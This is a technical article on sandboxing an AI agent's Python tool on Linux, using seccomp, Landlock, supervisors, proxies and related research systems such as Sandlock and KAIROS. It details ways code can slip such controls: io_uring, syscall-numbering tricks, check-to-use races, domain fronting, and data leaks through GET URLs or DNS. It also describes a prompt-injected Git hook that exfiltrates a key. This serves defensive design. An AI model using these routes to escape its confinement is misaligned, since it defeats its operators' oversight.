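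The same limit applies to file paths. The filter can read the flags passed to openat, so it could refuse every attempt to open a file for writing. But openat's second argument holds only the memory address of the text "/work/data.csv", and on another call the same address could hold the SSH key's path.

By design, seccomp filters cannot follow pointers. If a filter read a file path from memory, another thread could change the path after the check but before the kernel used it. The Linux kernel documentation lists protection against such check-to-use races as an advantage of seccomp over other ways of intercepting system calls. The sandbox therefore has to control paths by other means, such as nsjail's mounts.

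Pointers also cause trouble with clone3, a newer version of clone. A program passes clone's flags directly as an argument but passes clone3's flags in a block of memory, so the filter can't distinguish a request for a thread from a request for a user namespace. The C library on most Linux systems, glibc, has used clone3 to start threads since version 2.34, according to a comment in the source code of ai-jail, a sandbox for coding agents. If the filter refuses clone3 with error 1, glibc doesn't try anything else, and all multi-threaded programs break. Error 38 suggests that the kernel is too old to have the call, so glibc falls back to clone, whose flags the filter can check. The sales policy's default action returns error 38 for clone3.

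Argument rules are easy to get wrong. In Kafel, a comma between two conditions means "or", so a developer who expects both conditions to apply gets a looser rule. Argument values are also 64 bits wide, but the kernel often uses only the lower 32, so a rule that blocks one exact 64-bit value may miss a call that the kernel treats as identical. *Security Policy*, the documentation for agent-sandbox, describes a filter that compares only the lower 32 bits to block two ioctl requests that could fake typing in the user's terminal.

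### Architecture checks and io_uring

A 64-bit x86 kernel usually also accepts 32-bit system calls, which are numbered differently. Number 11 is munmap, which releases memory, in the 64-bit set, but execve in the 32-bit set. A filter that checks only the number could therefore permit a different call from the one its author intended, so every filter should check the architecture first. The Linux kernel documentation calls skipping this check the biggest pitfall in using seccomp.

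The architecture check doesn't catch x32, a third calling convention that uses the same architecture code as 64-bit calls but sets one high bit in the call number. An allowlist refuses x32 calls because the numbers with that bit set aren't on the list, but a denylist has to block those versions of its numbers too.

io_uring, a Linux feature for fast input and output, needs a rule of its own. A program normally makes one system call for each operation, and the filter can judge each of them. With io_uring, the program puts requests into a queue in shared memory, and the kernel carries them out. The filter can examine the calls that set up and run the queue, but not the operations inside it. An operation that the filter would refuse as a system call, such as opening a file or a connection, could therefore go through. Trail of Bits recommends blocking io_uring, and notes that the container system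 Docker does so by default. A Python script that reads one file loses nothing by this.

A few operations never reach the filter because they don't need the kernel. Linux maps a small library into each process, and this library can usually read the clock without a system call. On some machines it falls back to a real call, so the sales policy permits clock_gettime even though a test on the developer's machine might never make that call.

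### Allowlists and blocklists

The sales policy is an allowlist, which permits the system calls it names and refuses all others. A blocklist does the reverse. The Linux man-pages strongly recommend allowlists because a blocklist needs an update whenever Linux adds a dangerous call or a dangerous option to an existing one.

Even so, ai-jail uses a blocklist. On a 64-bit x86 machine it blocks 43 calls, or 48 in its stricter mode. The reason given in a code comment is that coding agents run arbitrary compilers and language runtimes, whose needs nobody can predict. The blocked calls include those for loading kernel modules, mounting filesystems, reading other processes' memory, changing the clock and using the kernel's store of keys. Seven of them are newer mounting calls that offer the same abilities as the classic mount call and would remain available if only mount were blocked.

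Blocklists in other agent sandboxes have missed important calls. *fix(linux-sandbox): block io_uring syscalls in no-network seccomp policy*, a change to OpenAI's Codex agent, appears from its title to have added io_uring to an existing filter that cuts off network access. An allowlist that omitted io_uring would have blocked it from the start. johntmyers (2026), in *fix(sandbox): harden seccomp filter to block dangerous syscalls*, made a similar correction to OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, whose filter had restricted only socket families. The change blocked nine more calls.

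Blocklists also differ according to what their users run:

| Call | ai-jail | *Security Policy* | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|
| io_uring_setup | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| ptrace, for debugging | Blocked | Allowed where the jail hides other processes | Blocked |
| unshare, for new namespaces | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked for user namespaces |
| memfd_create, for files in memory | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

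The sandbox in *Security Policy* serves researchers on shared computing clusters, who use debuggers and nested containers. Blocking memfd_create there would break machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch, but OpenShell's developer saw no legitimate use for it in an agent's runtime. Both choices can be sound, but copying a list from one setting to the other could break programs or leave out protections.

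A blocklist is defensible for a whole coding agent, which may run programs as different as a compiler and a database. The case for it is much weaker for run_python, which always starts the same interpreter. A developer can find out which system calls that interpreter needs, and if a model-written script then makes an unusual one, blocking it is probably worthwhile.

### Returning an error or killing the process

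A filter can refuse a call by returning an error or by killing the program, and the better choice depends on the call. Rustbox's *Seccomp Filtering* describes another sandbox for running code, which uses three responses. The sandbox returns "not implemented" for features that programs try out at start-up, such as io_uring, and "not permitted" for calls made by crash handlers. It kills the process for calls that mostly help an attacker, such as ptrace and bpf.

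Returning an error for a blocked call suits agents because it leaves the program running. If a script totals the sales correctly and then tries to delete a temporary file, only the deletion fails. The model can read the error message and change the script. Killing the process could lose totals that Python hadn't yet printed.

But an error can also mislead. The Linux man-pages demonstrate this with a filter on whoami, a command that prints the user's name. When the filter returned an error for the write call, whoami ran but printed nothing, not even an error message. When it refused execve with an arbitrary error number, the command failed with "Cannot assign requested address", which is unrelated to the cause. An agent could waste several attempts responding to a message like that. *Security Policy* reports that agents typically respond to refused file access by trying to repair their environment,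 for example by rerunning the command with sudo or installing packages. Its remedy is a short instruction telling the agent that it is in a sandbox and should report the refusal to the user. The run_python harness could add a similar note to the tool's result.

Returning an error also lets hostile code try one call after another and learn which ones work. The sales policy still returns errors for most blocked calls, on the assumption that mistakes are much more common than attacks. It kills the process only for calls that an ordinary sales script wouldn't make by accident.

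### Deriving and maintaining the policy

A developer can build an allowlist by watching what the tool does:

1. Trace. Run a varied set of trusted scripts under strace, a program that prints every system call another program makes. Include scripts that fail, because error handling often uses calls that a successful run does not.
2. Log. Put those calls in the policy and set the default to LOG. The kernel then records any call missing from the list but still runs it, so this stage is unsuitable for untrusted code.
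3. Tighten. Look up each recorded call, add the ones the tool needs, and put conditions on those with dangerous options. Then replace LOG with an error.
4. Test. Run the scripts again, then check that forbidden actions fail, including a call from a 32-bit program.

The weakness of this approach is that no set of test scripts uses every feature of Python. Linux man-pages warns that a filter can cause bugs in rarely used parts of a program that testing doesn't reach. nsjail's --seccomp_log option records every filter result except "allow", so the developer can see which refusals occur in real use.

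Some research tools generate policies automatically. *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a dozen approaches to filtering. One tool, sysfilter, examines a compiled program and lists every system call it could reach, but the list is too long when the program uses shared libraries. *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (2020) presents another, Chestnut, which makes a preliminary list in the same way and then refines it by running the program. These methods are less suited to an interpreter such as Python, because analyzing its compiled code can show which calls Python is able to make, but not which ones a script the model hasn't written yet will need.

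A correct policy can stop working when a library changes. Kafel's documentation contains an older copy of the restricted shell's policy, which lists 27 calls instead of 28 because it lacks openat. Linux man-pages records that glibc's function for opening files switched from the open call to openat in version 2.26, released in August 2017, seven months after the session in the example. This is probably why openat was added to the nsjail copy. With the older list, a shell on a newer system would die while loading its libraries. The move to clone3 in glibc 2.34 caused similar trouble for filters that returned the wrong error.

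The sales policy returns error 38 by default, which makes such changes less disruptive because a library that tries a new call will often fall back to an older one. This default wouldn't have helped with openat, because glibc stopped using the old call entirely. The safest course is to keep the jail's Python and C library at fixed versions and repeat the tests before upgrading either.

Some restrictions are better enforced outside the filter. In December 2025, *codex-linux-sandbox*, the Linux sandbox in OpenAI's Codex, had to permit sendmsg and recvmsg again because one of its developers' own tools needed them. Programs can use these calls to pass each other open files and connections. The developers reasoned that it was better to keep dangerous files and connections out of the sandbox than to block the calls that transfer them. nsjail already does much of this by closing inherited files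 before it starts the tool.

### Figma's rendering server

Figma, which makes design software, uses seccomp filters with and without nsjail. sysdesign-wiki's *Figma — Server-side sandboxing* (2026) summarises the company's account of RenderServer, a C++ program that turns design files into images. Anyone who can upload a design can send input to RenderServer, and a malicious file might exploit a flaw in the program or its image and font libraries.

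Figma runs the GPU version of RenderServer under nsjail, with namespaces, resource limits and a system-call filter. The version without graphics acceleration runs with only a system-call filter, but Figma's engineers had to restructure it first. They couldn't restructure the GPU version enough to rely on a filter alone, because it loads fonts and images while it renders.

A seccomp filter can't follow pointers, so it can't read the path passed to openat or confine the call to one directory. If a program opens fonts throughout its work, the filter has to keep allowing openat, and something else has to hide the other files. In nsjail, the mounts do that. If a program can open everything it needs beforehand, it can then install a filter that blocks any further opens, and it doesn't need a private file tree to protect the other files.

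According to sysdesign-wiki, launchers such as nsjail add tens to low hundreds of milliseconds of startup time to each run, while a filter that lasts for the life of a process adds no such delay. This kind of filter is also simpler, but it requires control of the source code.

run_python resembles the graphics version, since nobody can restructure a script that the model hasn't written yet. A trusted wrapper could go part of the way. It could start Python, import the usual libraries, read data.csv into memory, and add a stricter filter without execve or openat before running the model's code. A script that needed an unexpected library would then fail, and the original policy would have to permit the call that installs filters.

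Rossi and colleagues built SysComb, which can switch to a different filter when a program reaches a chosen point in its code, without changing the program. It relies on eBPF, a more capable successor to the language of seccomp filters, and works on Linux 6.6 or later. Loading eBPF programs usually requires administrative privileges, so SysComb would be awkward for a supervisor that runs from an ordinary account.

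### What filtering costs

The kernel does extra work on each system call, but this slows most programs only slightly. Perot measured the slowdown in gVisor, a sandbox that runs programs on a substitute kernel and uses seccomp to restrict that kernel's own system calls. Replacing the filter with one that allowed everything cut the time for a large software build by up to 3.4 seconds, or about 3.6%. gVisor's filter is long and complicated, so a short allowlist should slow programs less.

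*SFIP* (2022) found a larger overhead, 15.23%, but its test measured only the time taken by system calls. If a script spends 5% of its time on system calls, the same overhead would slow it by about 0.8% (0.05 × 15.23%).

Since version 5.11, Linux can also skip the filter for many calls. When a process installs a filter, the kernel records which calls the filter always allows, whatever their arguments. In the sales policy, this applies to 45 of the 46 permitted calls. The exception is clone, for which the kernel has to run the filter each time to check the flags. Even argument checks add little overhead. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) found that they added less than 2% to the slowdown from filters that checked only call numbers. Some tests ran faster with a filter than without one, so the differences were partly noise.

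## Rules on paths and decisions by a supervisor

Because a seccomp filter can't follow pointers, it can't decide which file a script may open, which server it may contact or which command line it may run. Landlock, a Linux security module, helps by applying rules about files and network ports inside the kernel. For decisions that no fixed rule can express, seccomp can pause a system call while a supervisor outside the sandbox examines it.

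### Landlock

An unprivileged process can use Landlock to limit its own access. It needs neither root nor a user namespace, so Landlock works even where administrators have turned user namespaces off. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the kernel's documentation for the module, describes four steps:

1. Create a rule set. The process lists the kinds of action it wants to control, such as writing files or connecting to TCP ports. The kernel will refuse these actions unless a rule allows them, but it generally leaves unlisted actions alone.
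2. Add rules. The process opens a file or directory and passes it to the kernel with a list of permitted actions. A rule on a directory covers everything beneath it.
3. Set the no-new-privileges flag, which nsjail already does.
4. Enforce the rule set. The process can't undo this, and every process it later starts inherits the restrictions. It can add up to 16 layers of rules, and the kernel allows an action only if every layer does.

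For the sales tool, the rules might look like this in outline:

```
control   read, list, execute, write, truncate, create, remove,
          TCP and UDP ports
allow     /usr, /lib, /lib64   read, list, execute
          /work/data.csv       read
          /work/out, /tmp      read, list, write, truncate,
                               create, remove
```

The script writes to the subdirectory /work/out because rules within a layer can only add rights. If a rule made all of /work writable, a read-only rule on data.csv would not prevent writes to that file, since the kernel grants access when any rule along the path does.

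A process under Landlock's file rules can't mount filesystems, so nsjail has to build the file tree first. A trusted wrapper inside the jail can then apply Landlock and start Python. The seccomp policy must permit Landlock's three system calls. The sales policy currently makes them fail with error 38, so the wrapper would treat the kernel as too old for Landlock.

What the wrapper does next matters, because Landlock has gained features in numbered versions:

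| Version | What a rule set could newly control |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reading, writing, executing, creating and removing files |
| 2 | Moving or linking files between directories, which version 1 always refused |
| 3 | Truncation, which cuts a file short or empties it |
| 4 | TCP ports |
| 5 | Device-specific commands sent through ioctl |
| 6 | Signals to processes outside the sandbox, and local connections to them through "abstract" Unix sockets |
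| 9 | Local connections through Unix sockets that have a file path |
| 10 | UDP ports |
| 12 | Capabilities and new namespaces |

Landlock versions 7, 8 and 11 changed logging and how a process applies its rules. The kernel version number doesn't reliably show which Landlock features a machine has. According to Landlock's newsletter, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.6 has Landlock version 5 on kernel 5.14, because Red Hat copied newer features into that kernel. *Landlock: Namespace and capability control*, a proposed kernel change, states that Linux 7.2 has version 10, so the namespace rules it proposes are newer than version 10.

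Salaün recommends a best-effort approach, in which a program applies whatever restrictions the kernel supports and runs without the rest. This suits a document viewer limiting the damage from its own bugs, since partial protection is better than none, but it is a bad choice for run_python. On a kernel that supports only version 2, for instance, the script could empty files it had no permission to write to. Sandlock, Wang and Zheng's sandbox for agent code, refuses to start on anything older than version 6. The run_python wrapper should also exit if a restriction it needs is missing.

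Even the latest version of Landlock leaves gaps. It can't stop a process from looking up a file's size and dates or from changing its permissions or owner, though ordinary Linux permissions still apply. It doesn't restrict files that were already open when the rules took effect. Its network rules apply to ports, so a rule that allows port 443 allows connections to every server that listens on that port.

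nsjail's mounts cover some of these gaps, because a script can't look up or alter a file that isn't in its file tree. Landlock in turn offers finer control, such as allowing a script to create files but not delete them. It would also help if a read-only mount turned out to be writable, a fault that nsjail 3.6 made less likely.

### Stating the guarantee formally

Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, trained a language model to work through shell commands and ran each command in a Landlock sandbox. They state the sandbox's guarantee in four lines. Let P be the command's process and all its descendants, W the workspace, R a fixed set of system directories and T a time limit. Then

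```
writes(P) ⊆ W          P writes only inside W
reads(P)  ⊆ W ∪ R      P reads only inside W or R
net(P)    = ∅          P has no network access
wall(P)   ≤ T          P runs for at most time T
```

Landlock enforces the two lines on files, and an empty network namespace enforces the third. A watchdog process enforces the fourth by killing the command's session after time T, which was 10 seconds in training. A text filter also rejects commands that look like recursive deletion or runaway process creation, since either could do damage within the permitted limits.

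This is a good specification for run_python, where W is /work/out and /tmp, and R is the system libraries and data.csv. But each line holds only to the extent that its mechanism enforces it, and three of the lines need care.

- Writes. Su and Wen's published list of Landlock rights leaves out truncation. If their code matches the list, a command could empty a file outside W, provided that ordinary permissions let its account change the file. Salaün advises always controlling writing and truncation together. Changes to a file's permissions also fall outside Landlock, so the guarantee covers only the contents of files.
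- Network. A network namespace doesn't block Unix sockets that have a file path, which local services use to accept requests. A command that can reach such a socket might persuade a service outside the sandbox to act for it. Landlock version 9 can prevent this. The sales policy does too, by refusing to create sockets.
- Time. A process can leave the session in which it started, and a watchdog that signals only that session would miss it. nsjail's process namespace avoids this.

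The specification also depends on the designer knowing W and R before the command starts. That holds for the sales tool, but less so for a coding agent that needs the network to install packages but shouldn't have it while running the tests, or for a tool that may contact only one named server.

### Pausing a call for the supervisor

For cases like these, a seccomp filter can return "notify" and leave the decision to a supervisor. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes the procedure, which Linux has supported since version 5.0. If the script tried to connect to a server, it would work like this:

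1. Before the script starts, the process that will run it installs a filter that returns "notify" for connect. The kernel gives this process a channel for notifications, which it passes to the supervisor.
2. The script calls connect. The kernel puts the calling thread to sleep without executing the call.
3. The supervisor receives the call number, the six arguments, the thread's number and an identifier for this notification.
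4. One argument points to the server's address. The supervisor opens the script's memory and copies the address.
5. The supervisor asks the kernel whether the notification is still valid. If the thread had died, Linux could have given its number to another process, and the supervisor would have read the wrong memory. A signal could also have interrupted the call, after which the script might have reused that memory for something else.
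6. The supervisor responds, and the thread wakes up.

The supervisor can respond to a call in three ways. It can deny the call and choose the error number the script receives. It can perform the operation itself and return the result. If the result is an open file or connection, the kernel can place it directly in the script's process. Or the supervisor can tell the kernel to execute the original call.

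Unlike a filter, a supervisor can keep track of earlier calls, so it could allow the execve call that starts Python and refuse all others. If the supervisor crashes, the paused calls fail with error 38 instead of going through.

### The check-to-use race

While the supervisor decides, the kernel pauses only the thread that made the call. Other threads in the same program keep running and can change the memory that the supervisor has just checked. Suppose the supervisor is checking file paths, and address X in the script's memory holds the path:

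| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Supervisor and kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls openat with the path at X | Running | Kernel pauses A and notifies the supervisor |
| 2 | Paused | Running | Supervisor reads "/work/data.csv" at X and approves it |
| 3 | Paused | Writes a forbidden path to X | Supervisor prepares its response |
| 4 | Paused | Running | Supervisor tells the kernel to continue |
| 5 | Receives the forbidden file | Running | Kernel reads X again and opens the file named there |

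The supervisor checked one path and the kernel used another. Checking faster would shorten the interval between the check and the use, but not remove it. Numeric arguments don't have this problem, because the kernel copies them when the call begins.

Garfinkel (2003) described this race and several related ones in *Traps and Pitfalls* after building Janus, a sandbox in which a separate program approved or refused system calls. In one variant, the path's text stays the same, but another process replaces the file with a symbolic link to a forbidden file. In another, a process moves the directory that a relative path starts from. Janus also kept its own record of which sockets a program had open, and that record could become wrong when the program duplicated a socket. Experienced Unix programmers wrote that code, and several other people read it over the following years without noticing the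 mistake.

In *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, Watson used these races to attack three existing tools that checked system calls in a similar way. The attacks could let an attacker gain privileges and evade auditing, so a supervisor that only records calls is vulnerable too.

The manual page for seccomp notification warns that the mechanism "can not be used to implement a security policy". Salaün gives a similar warning about sandboxes that enforce restrictions from ordinary processes. Yet several agent sandboxes use notification to decide which connections to allow. Their safety depends mostly on how the supervisor responds.

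A supervisor can safely deny a call, because the kernel never executes it. It can safely tell the kernel to continue only if something else would block the call should its arguments change after the supervisor checks them. For example, a supervisor can let openat continue when Landlock already limits which files the script can open, because Landlock checks the file that the kernel actually reaches.

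The supervisor can avoid the race by performing the operation itself, if its copy of the arguments fully determines what will happen. This is the case when connecting to a numeric network address. The supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and connects with it, so later changes in the script's memory have no effect. It must also take its own handle on the script's socket, because another thread could make the socket's number refer to a different socket.

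A file path can lead to a different file after the supervisor checks it, even if the supervisor has a private copy of the text. Someone could replace a file or directory on the path with a symbolic link before the supervisor opens the file. The supervisor isn't subject to the script's Landlock rules, so it might then open a file that the script couldn't. Garfinkel's remedy is to follow the path one component at a time and check each symbolic link. Leaving paths to Landlock is simpler wherever a fixed rule is enough.

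Janus copied system-call arguments into kernel memory before checking them, so that they couldn't change after the check. This copying took about a quarter of the code in its kernel module, and Janus still didn't support multi-threaded programs. *Ostia* (Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum, 2004) followed Janus with a "delegating" design, in which a trusted process obtains resources for the sandboxed one.

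### Sandlock's division of work

Sandlock, published by Wang and Zheng in May 2026, makes each decision at the earliest point where it can do so safely. If the answer is available before the program starts, Sandlock gives the kernel a fixed rule. It involves the supervisor only when the answer depends on what the program does.

| Decision | How Sandlock enforces it |
|---|---|
| Which directories the program can read or write | Landlock |
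| Which TCP ports it can use, if any host is acceptable | Landlock |
| Which system calls to refuse outright | seccomp filter |
| Which hosts it can contact | The supervisor makes the connection |
| Which command line it can run | The supervisor freezes the program, then checks |
| Whether to keep its file changes | The supervisor redirects them to a separate directory |

If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce a rule without a race, Sandlock refuses the operation.

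For connections, the supervisor duplicates the script's socket and connects the duplicate to the address it has checked. Both refer to the same underlying connection, so the script's socket becomes connected too.

Command lines are harder to check because the supervisor can't run execve on another process's behalf. It has to let the original call continue, and the kernel then reads the arguments again. Sandlock therefore uses ptrace, the kernel's debugging interface, to stop every thread and process that could change those arguments in memory. If the host doesn't allow this use of ptrace, Sandlock blocks the execve call.

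Even a reliable reading of the command line doesn't show what a program will do, because hostile code can rename a forbidden tool or reimplement it. Wang and Zheng use the command line mainly to notice when a task enters a new phase. For example, their callback, a function the harness supplies, could cut off the network when an agent finishes installing packages and starts the test program. The sales tool has only one phase and no network access, so it doesn't need this.

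Other developers divide the work in much the same way. *Airlock* (2026) describes NVIDIA's OpenShell, which uses Landlock for paths and seccomp to forward every socket call to a supervisor that opens the real connections. Landstrip, a smaller sandbox, combines Landlock with a seccomp broker that handles only bind and connect. Its developer, Sakkinen, argues that agents need stricter protection against races because they react quickly to their surroundings. A program that can keep trying can more easily exploit a race that a person would rarely exploit by hand.

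### Reversible file changes

A path rule has to permit or refuse a write immediately, often before anyone can tell whether the write is harmful. Sandlock can postpone that decision by giving the program a copy-on-write workspace. When the program changes a file, the supervisor puts the changed version in a separate directory and leaves the original alone. Later reads return the changed version, and directory listings combine the original and changed files. When the program exits, the harness can commit the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. A dry-run mode shows the changes without applying them.

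This would suit a version of the sales tool that cleans up data.csv instead of only reading it. The harness could check that the new file has the expected columns and roughly the expected number of rows before replacing the original, so a script that emptied the file by mistake would do no lasting damage. Sandlock can't reverse network requests, although Wang and Zheng suggest holding them until the harness accepts the run.

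*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs the whole agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and holds some network requests. In its example, an agent follows a malicious setup guide and installs a Git hook, a script that runs whenever someone commits code. Many legitimate projects install hooks, so the write alone is weak evidence of an attack. KAIROS puts the hook in a staged copy and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits its work, the hook runs and tries to send out a private key. KAIROS blocks the request and discards the hook based on this evidence.

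KAIROS can delay a network request only if the agent doesn't need the real reply, in which case KAIROS gives it a placeholder. If the agent does need the real reply, KAIROS has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it. KAIROS uses a written policy to decide most cases and leaves the rest to a language model or a person.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, KAIROS reduced the attackers' success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 82.7% without a defense. A stricter version that refused every uncertain action stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks. This suggests that delaying decisions mainly helps the agent complete legitimate tasks. It adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation. That is small compared with the time a model takes to respond, but a software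 build with 10,000 file operations would take 19 seconds longer.

A prompt injection can also manipulate a language model that makes the final decision, so Hempel and colleagues let the model decide only the cases that the policy leaves open. Their results come from their own tests, which included an attacker who adapted to the system.

### Stages with different rights

Sandlock can also divide a task into stages that run in separate sandboxes and pass data through a pipe. In Wang and Zheng's example, one command reads a private file and another converts the text to capital letters. Only the first can open the file. An attacker who took over the second would receive whatever came through the pipe but couldn't read anything else in the private directory.

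The sales configuration already keeps the model's Python off the network and has trusted code do the sending. Sandlock could run that trusted code in a second stage with its own limits, which would let it contact the web service but not open data.csv. An instruction hidden in data.csv might influence the first stage, but that stage couldn't send anything out by itself.

A compromised script in the first stage could still send customer names through the pipe in place of totals, because Sandlock controls what each stage can do, not what the stages send each other. The second stage should accept only the expected format, for example a known region name and one number per line. The script could still leak some information by encoding it in the numbers. The developer also has to choose the division between stages well, since Sandlock will enforce a poor one too.

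### Tests and measurements

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of Sandlock's rules. Eight covered a forbidden and a permitted version of four actions: reading a file, writing a file, connecting to a host, and opening a private directory from a pipeline stage. The other two tested attempts to exceed limits of four processes and 64 MB of memory. All ten gave the right result, which shows that the rules work in ordinary use, but none simulated an attacker trying to exploit a race condition.

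The performance tests ran on a single workstation with a six-core AMD processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18.

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times Sandlock's time |
| Redis database, writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
| Small network round trip, median | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

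Sandlock therefore adds about 5 milliseconds to each start. Docker adds roughly 260 milliseconds, so starting containers for 100 short tool calls would take about 26 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for Sandlock. Wang and Zheng didn't time nsjail, so their results are little evidence of whether run_python would start faster under Sandlock.

Redis ran at nearly full speed because most of its work stayed in the kernel. Sandlock used only its default fixed rules in that test, and the supervisor mainly set up the listening socket. In the round-trip test, the supervisor handled every message, which added 35 microseconds. That is a 0.035% increase for a web request that takes 100 milliseconds, but a total of 35 seconds for a program that exchanges a million small messages with a local database. None of the published tests timed the copy-on-write workspace, whose default version sends many file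 operations through the supervisor.

Sandlock doesn't use cgroups, so its supervisor counts memory and processes by watching system calls. Wang and Zheng consider this enough for accidents but recommend cgroups against hostile code. The sales tool should keep the cgroup limits that nsjail sets.

These preliminary results come from Sandlock's own developers, one of whom works at the company that publishes it. Common tools such as Python, Node and make ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories, but there has been no systematic study of compatibility. Sandlock does not try to protect against kernel flaws, and Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM for running hostile code from many customers on one machine.

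## Controlling network access

The sales configuration gives the model's Python no network access, and trusted code outside the jail sends the totals to the web service. This is the safest arrangement, but it works only if the script needs nothing from the network while it runs. A script that installs packages or queries a service partway through needs network access. The developer then has to limit egress, the traffic leaving the sandbox, to the services the task requires.

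### What each control can distinguish

Suppose run_python itself has to send the totals to a service at reports.example. Some network controls can specify that permission more precisely than others.

| Control | What it can distinguish |
|---|---|
| seccomp rule on socket calls | One address family from another, such as IPv4 from Netlink |
| Empty network namespace | Nothing, because no traffic leaves |
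| Landlock port rule | Port 443 from port 25, on any server |
| Firewall with an address allowlist | One numeric address and port from another |
| Proxy that reads host names | reports.example from other.example |
| Proxy that reads whole requests | Sending totals from deleting a report |

The simplest controls are enough when a tool needs the network only at the start. In nilenso's *Sandboxing Megasthenes*, a code-research agent first copies a repository into its sandbox. A seccomp filter then blocks network calls while the agent's tools examine the files.

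A system-call rule can't express "may reach one service". In simplified form, the script would make these calls:

```
sendto(3, 0x7FFD1C40, 33, ...)    asks a name server about reports.example
socket(2, 1, 0)                   creates an IPv4 socket
connect(4, 0x7FFD1D80, 16)        memory there holds 203.0.113.20, port 443
sendto(4, 0x7F3A8F30, 517, ...)   sends encrypted data
```

A seccomp filter would struggle to apply the rule even if it could follow the pointers in these calls. The service's name appears only in the lookup, which is an ordinary message to another machine. When the script then calls connect, the kernel has a numeric address but no record of the name.

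A firewall, or a supervisor like Sandlock's, can check the numeric address. This works well for an internal server whose address never changes. But public services change addresses, and many use a content network, a company that serves many customers' sites from shared machines. If 203.0.113.20 belongs to a content network, a rule that permits it may permit thousands of other sites. The hosting company Vercel offers rules based on domain names for services that share addresses.

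### A request through a proxy

A proxy is a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. In Claude Code on Linux, sandboxed commands run in a network namespace with no outside connection. According to Anthropic, their traffic can leave only through a Unix socket that leads to a proxy outside the sandbox. The same design would carry the sales request like this:

1. Python's web library reads the environment variable HTTPS_PROXY, which gives a port on the jail's loopback interface.
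2. The library connects to that port. A small relay program listening there passes the data through the Unix socket to the proxy.
3. The library asks the proxy, in plain text, to connect to reports.example on port 443.
4. The proxy compares the name and port with its allowlist and refuses the request if they don't match.
5. The proxy looks up the name and checks the address it gets back.
6. The proxy connects to that address and tells the library that the connection is ready.
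7. The script and the service set up encryption over this connection, and the script sends its totals.

The developer would have to permit IPv4 sockets in the seccomp policy and set HTTPS_PROXY in the nsjail configuration. Programs that honor the variable use it to find the proxy. The line `clone_newnet: true` would stay, because the namespace prevents scripts that ignore the variable from reaching the network by any other route.

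Some legitimate programs ignore it too. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that most database drivers and plain ssh can't connect from inside the sandbox, even to an allowed host. It also notes that an allowlist entry without a port permits every port on that host, so the entry for the sales tool should include 443.

The address check in step 5 prevents an allowed name from leading back into the developer's own systems. Whoever controls a domain can point its name at any address, including 169.254.169.254, where many cloud machines can obtain credentials. Claude Code's proxy refuses names that resolve only to local addresses of this kind, but it connects to private ranges such as 10.0.0.0/8. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell's proxy also blocks private addresses unless the policy specifically permits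 them, for example by giving the exact host name. The proxy should connect to the address it checked instead of looking up the name again, because the answer could change between lookups and create another check-to-use race.

### Encrypted traffic

Most web traffic uses TLS, which encrypts the data exchanged between the script and the service. The proxy can see which host the script requests, how much data passes and when, but not the method, path or content of the request.

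Some proxies also check the host name that TLS normally sends unencrypted at the start of a connection. Vercel's firewall does this and rejects unauthorised destinations before the sandbox can transmit any data. But the script supplies that name as well. On a content delivery network, it could name an allowed site when opening the connection and then request a different site inside the encrypted traffic, a technique called domain fronting. Docker describes the weakness as inherent to HTTPS proxying, and Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, an open-source project's guide to confining agents, lists it among the attacks its setup doesn't defend against.

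The proxy has to decrypt the request to read it. It gives the script a certificate it made for reports.example, decrypts and checks the request, and forwards it to the real service over a second encrypted connection. The script will accept this certificate only if the jail trusts the authority that signed it, so the developer has to install the proxy's certificate authority there. OpenShell creates a new authority for each sandbox and sets the environment variables that common tools use to find trusted certificates. Separate authorities are a sensible precaution, since anyone who stole the key to a shared one could impersonate any site to every sandbox.

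An inspecting proxy can require the host in the request to match the host of the connection, which blocks domain fronting. It can also enforce a much narrower rule:

```
allow   POST   reports.example:443   /v1/sales-totals
refuse  everything else
```

The proxy has to decrypt traffic to inspect it, so it handles unencrypted copies of everything, including passwords. Inspection also breaks programs that accept only one particular certificate or that identify themselves with their own certificate. OpenShell lets developers exempt the destinations these programs connect to, but then it can't inspect that traffic. Its request rules start in "audit" mode, which logs violations but still forwards the requests, so developers have to switch to enforcement to block them.

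Restricting HTTP methods can't prevent every data leak. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a limited network mode in OpenAI's Codex that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which programs use to read from a service. This mode protects an allowed service against unwanted changes, but it protects much less against data theft, because a script can put data in the web address of a GET request.

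An allowlist entry for an exact host name can still be too broad. Anyone with an account can store files on github.com, so a script that follows an attacker's instructions might upload data there with the attacker's credentials. Apache Magpie lists such hosts as a gap in its own allowlist. A proxy that reads only host names can't distinguish the user's account from the attacker's.

### Name lookups

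A sandbox that blocks every connection can still leak data if it permits DNS lookups. The resolver usually forwards a query to the domain's own server, where the domain's owner can read it, so a script could hide a secret in the name it looks up. A name can have at most 253 characters. Leaking a 1 MB file would therefore take roughly 4,000 lookups, which a monitor should notice, but many API keys are short enough to fit in one.

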